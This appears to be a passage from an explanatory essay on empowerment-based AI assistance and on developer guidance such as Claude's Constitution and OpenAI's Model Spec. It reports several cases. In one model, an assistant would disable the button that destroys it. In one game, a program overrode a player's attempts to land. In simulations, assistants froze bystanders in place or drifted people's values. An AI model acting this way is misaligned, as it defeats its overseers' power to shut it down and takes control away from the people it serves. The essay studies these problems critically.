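Another approach is to stop guessing the goal and make it easier for the person to reach whatever goal they have. Researchers measure this with a quantity called empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition from 2005:

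empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

- s is the current situation, A is the person's next few actions, and S′ is the situation they end up in.
- H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for questions. The first H measures how varied the results could be, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once we know what the person did.
- p(A) is how often the person would choose each sequence of actions. The formula uses whichever mixture gives the highest value.

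Empowerment is how much control the person's actions could give them over what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is log₂ of the number of different situations the person can reach. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If we count staying put as one outcome, opening only door B gives the person two outcomes, or 1 bit. Opening B and C gives three, or 1.58 bits, and opening all four adds nothing more. If a coin toss decided where the person went regardless of what they did, their empowerment would be zero, even though the results would vary.

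Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid world. A simulated person was trapped between four blocks that only the robot could move.

| How the robot chose its actions | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from a list of two that included it | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from a list of two that left it out | 55% | 3.3 |
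| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the robot had usually pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block and did nothing that could correct the robot's guess. Increasing the person's empowerment was slower but avoided this problem. It suits an assistant whose list of goals may be wrong, but is a poor choice when the list is short and correct.

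In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a difficult game while a program that couldn't see the landing site adjusted their controls. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary version of the program, and 33% of the time when the researchers added a small bonus for a rough estimate of empowerment. The bonus made the craft steadier. But when the researchers gave it too much weight, the program overrode the player's attempts to land and kept the craft hovering, because a craft has more possible moves in the air than on the ground.

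### Later versions

The 2005 definition includes things that the person could do but never would. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version based on how the person really behaves:

effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ), added up over every step t

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the situation at that step, s⁺ is a future situation, and γ is the discount rate. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict that future situation.

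They tested it in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The partner was a program trained to imitate people. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward function | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
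| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. These are clear gains, but the two older methods were weak competition, since random actions matched or beat both nearly everywhere. The experiments also didn't include real people.

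Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward on average. The proof assumes that every pattern of wants is equally likely beforehand. The researchers chose this assumption and could not have derived it from any amount of observation. It also makes the guarantee an average over all imaginable people, which may offer little assurance to someone with unusual wants.

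*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. When the next few words are predictable, the programmer gains little control by typing them. The researchers therefore trained a small model to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each training example, they kept the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%, the next three words each have a probability of 95%, and the fourth has a probability of 50%. The first three words together have a probability of 86% and all four have 43%, so the assistant learns to suggest three.

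Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, and 61% found its suggestions more relevant, though the difference in relevance wasn't statistically significant. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. The study used only competition-style programming problems, and it can't separate the effect of the empowerment rule from that of training on similar problems. The method also depends on predicting what a programmer would write next, so it still relies partly on inference.

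### When more options don't help

Myers and colleagues give a simple case in which more options are not what people want. A couple who have a child will have far fewer holidays to choose from, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child. Many of the things people care about most, such as marriages and careers, involve giving up alternatives.

Options can also be useless if there are too many to choose from well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how reliably they would attain each possible goal:

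power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, added up over every possible goal g

C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g, reduced if it takes a long time. ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose someone chooses from a menu by noisy rationality with a β of 2, and exactly one item is what they want. If we ignore delays, the results are:

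| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Plain empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 | 0.65 |

By this measure, 20 menu items are worth barely more than two. By contrast, an assistant that maximised plain empowerment would keep adding items. It would also ignore social norms, and it would have no reason to confirm an order, because the formula makes no allowance for mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, an assistant using their measure would ask for confirmation once if the person gave the wrong order 10% of the time.

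Heitzig and Potham's measure has its own problems. In another model, the assistant would usually let the person pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because the person could attain fewer goals without its help. Someone who presses that button presumably knows this and wants to be rid of the assistant anyway. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that ζ and the other settings are normative choices, which the researchers made in this case.

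An assistant can also keep one person's options open by closing off someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that served one person while a bystander moved around the same small grid. Compared with an assistant acting at random, one that increased the person's empowerment reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. One that inferred the person's goal did so in 49% to 96%, with the highest figure when it could freeze the bystander in place. Direct alignment ignores effects on others, so none of this counts as a failure by that standard.

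As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal in the sum by how likely the person is to have it. At first the assistant would keep many options open. As it learned from cues and answers, it would concentrate on the goals this person seemed to have. It would then help the couple prepare for a child if it had noticed that they wanted one.

### How serving someone's intent can weaken their control

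Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an assistant can do what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives. Their argument has three steps:

1. An assistant that makes suggestions every day helps to form the intentions it serves, as with the person who came to like jazz.
2. An assistant that designers reward for matching intentions can succeed by meeting people's wants or by making those wants simpler and more predictable. As problems get harder, the second becomes the easier way.
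3. People may not notice. The feeling of being in control comes partly from a match between what we expected and what happened, and experimenters have produced it in people who weren't in control.

This can happen without anyone planning it and without the assistant seeking power for itself. In the paper's simulations, AI systems changed people's values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the results show that such drift is possible but not how fast it would happen in real people.

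Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should score the effect on a person's future options separately from the reward, and give losses extra weight. Otherwise a large gain in one part of life could justify wiping out another. Suppose cooking and painting are each worth 5 to someone. An assistant takes over the cooking, so painting rises to 9 while cooking falls to 2 as the person loses the skill. The total rises from 10 to 11. But if an activity that has lost value counts for only a quarter of its remaining value, the total falls to 9.5, and the assistant should leave the cooking alone unless the immediate reward makes up the difference.

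*Who's in Charge?* doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. The test is whether people's judgments and actions fit their own values, so the many people who don't care about cooking would lose nothing important by forgetting how. This seems closer to what most people want from a helper. But for privacy reasons the researchers could analyse only single conversations, and the drift that worries Mitelut and colleagues would take many.

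Mitelut and colleagues assume that having goals to choose from matters, whatever the person wants at the moment, and they count only goals that promote the person's well-being. They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to do the evaluating, because people can't foresee the effects of complicated actions. An AI system would then judge which of a person's goals are good for them, which is also a way for the person to lose control.

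### Guidance from developers

The companies that make assistants can't wait for these disputes to end, so they write their own guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls it the "final authority", meaning all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a formal and public framework for model behaviour.

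Both companies ask their models to look past the literal words of a request without replacing it with a different one. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the person's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. For hard cases, Anthropic suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. This is close to the role-based standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed.

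OpenAI has a specific rule for when the model doesn't know exactly what the person wants. Under version 2.0 of its Model Spec, from early 2025, the model should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In a conversation, the model should usually make an attempt and say what it has assumed, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment, but similarly says that during long tasks the best time to stop and check is just before an action that could destroy something.

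Tim's request to "call Jon" would probably have much the same result under either company's guidance. A conscientious professional would call Tim's brother, and a model following OpenAI's rule could first say that it was calling Jonathan, giving Tim a chance to stop it.

Both companies assume that the person means what the company expects a reasonable person to mean. The companies chose this assumption, and most of the people whose requests it governs have never read the documents. Outsiders can at least read written guidance and object to it, which they can't do with a reward function inside a model. But the guidance describes what the company intends, and Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude won't always behave as the constitution describes.

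People can change some of these defaults. OpenAI classes its rule about assumptions and questions as a guideline, which means a user can override it without saying so explicitly. To apply the rule properly, the model has to notice when a user doesn't want any more questions.
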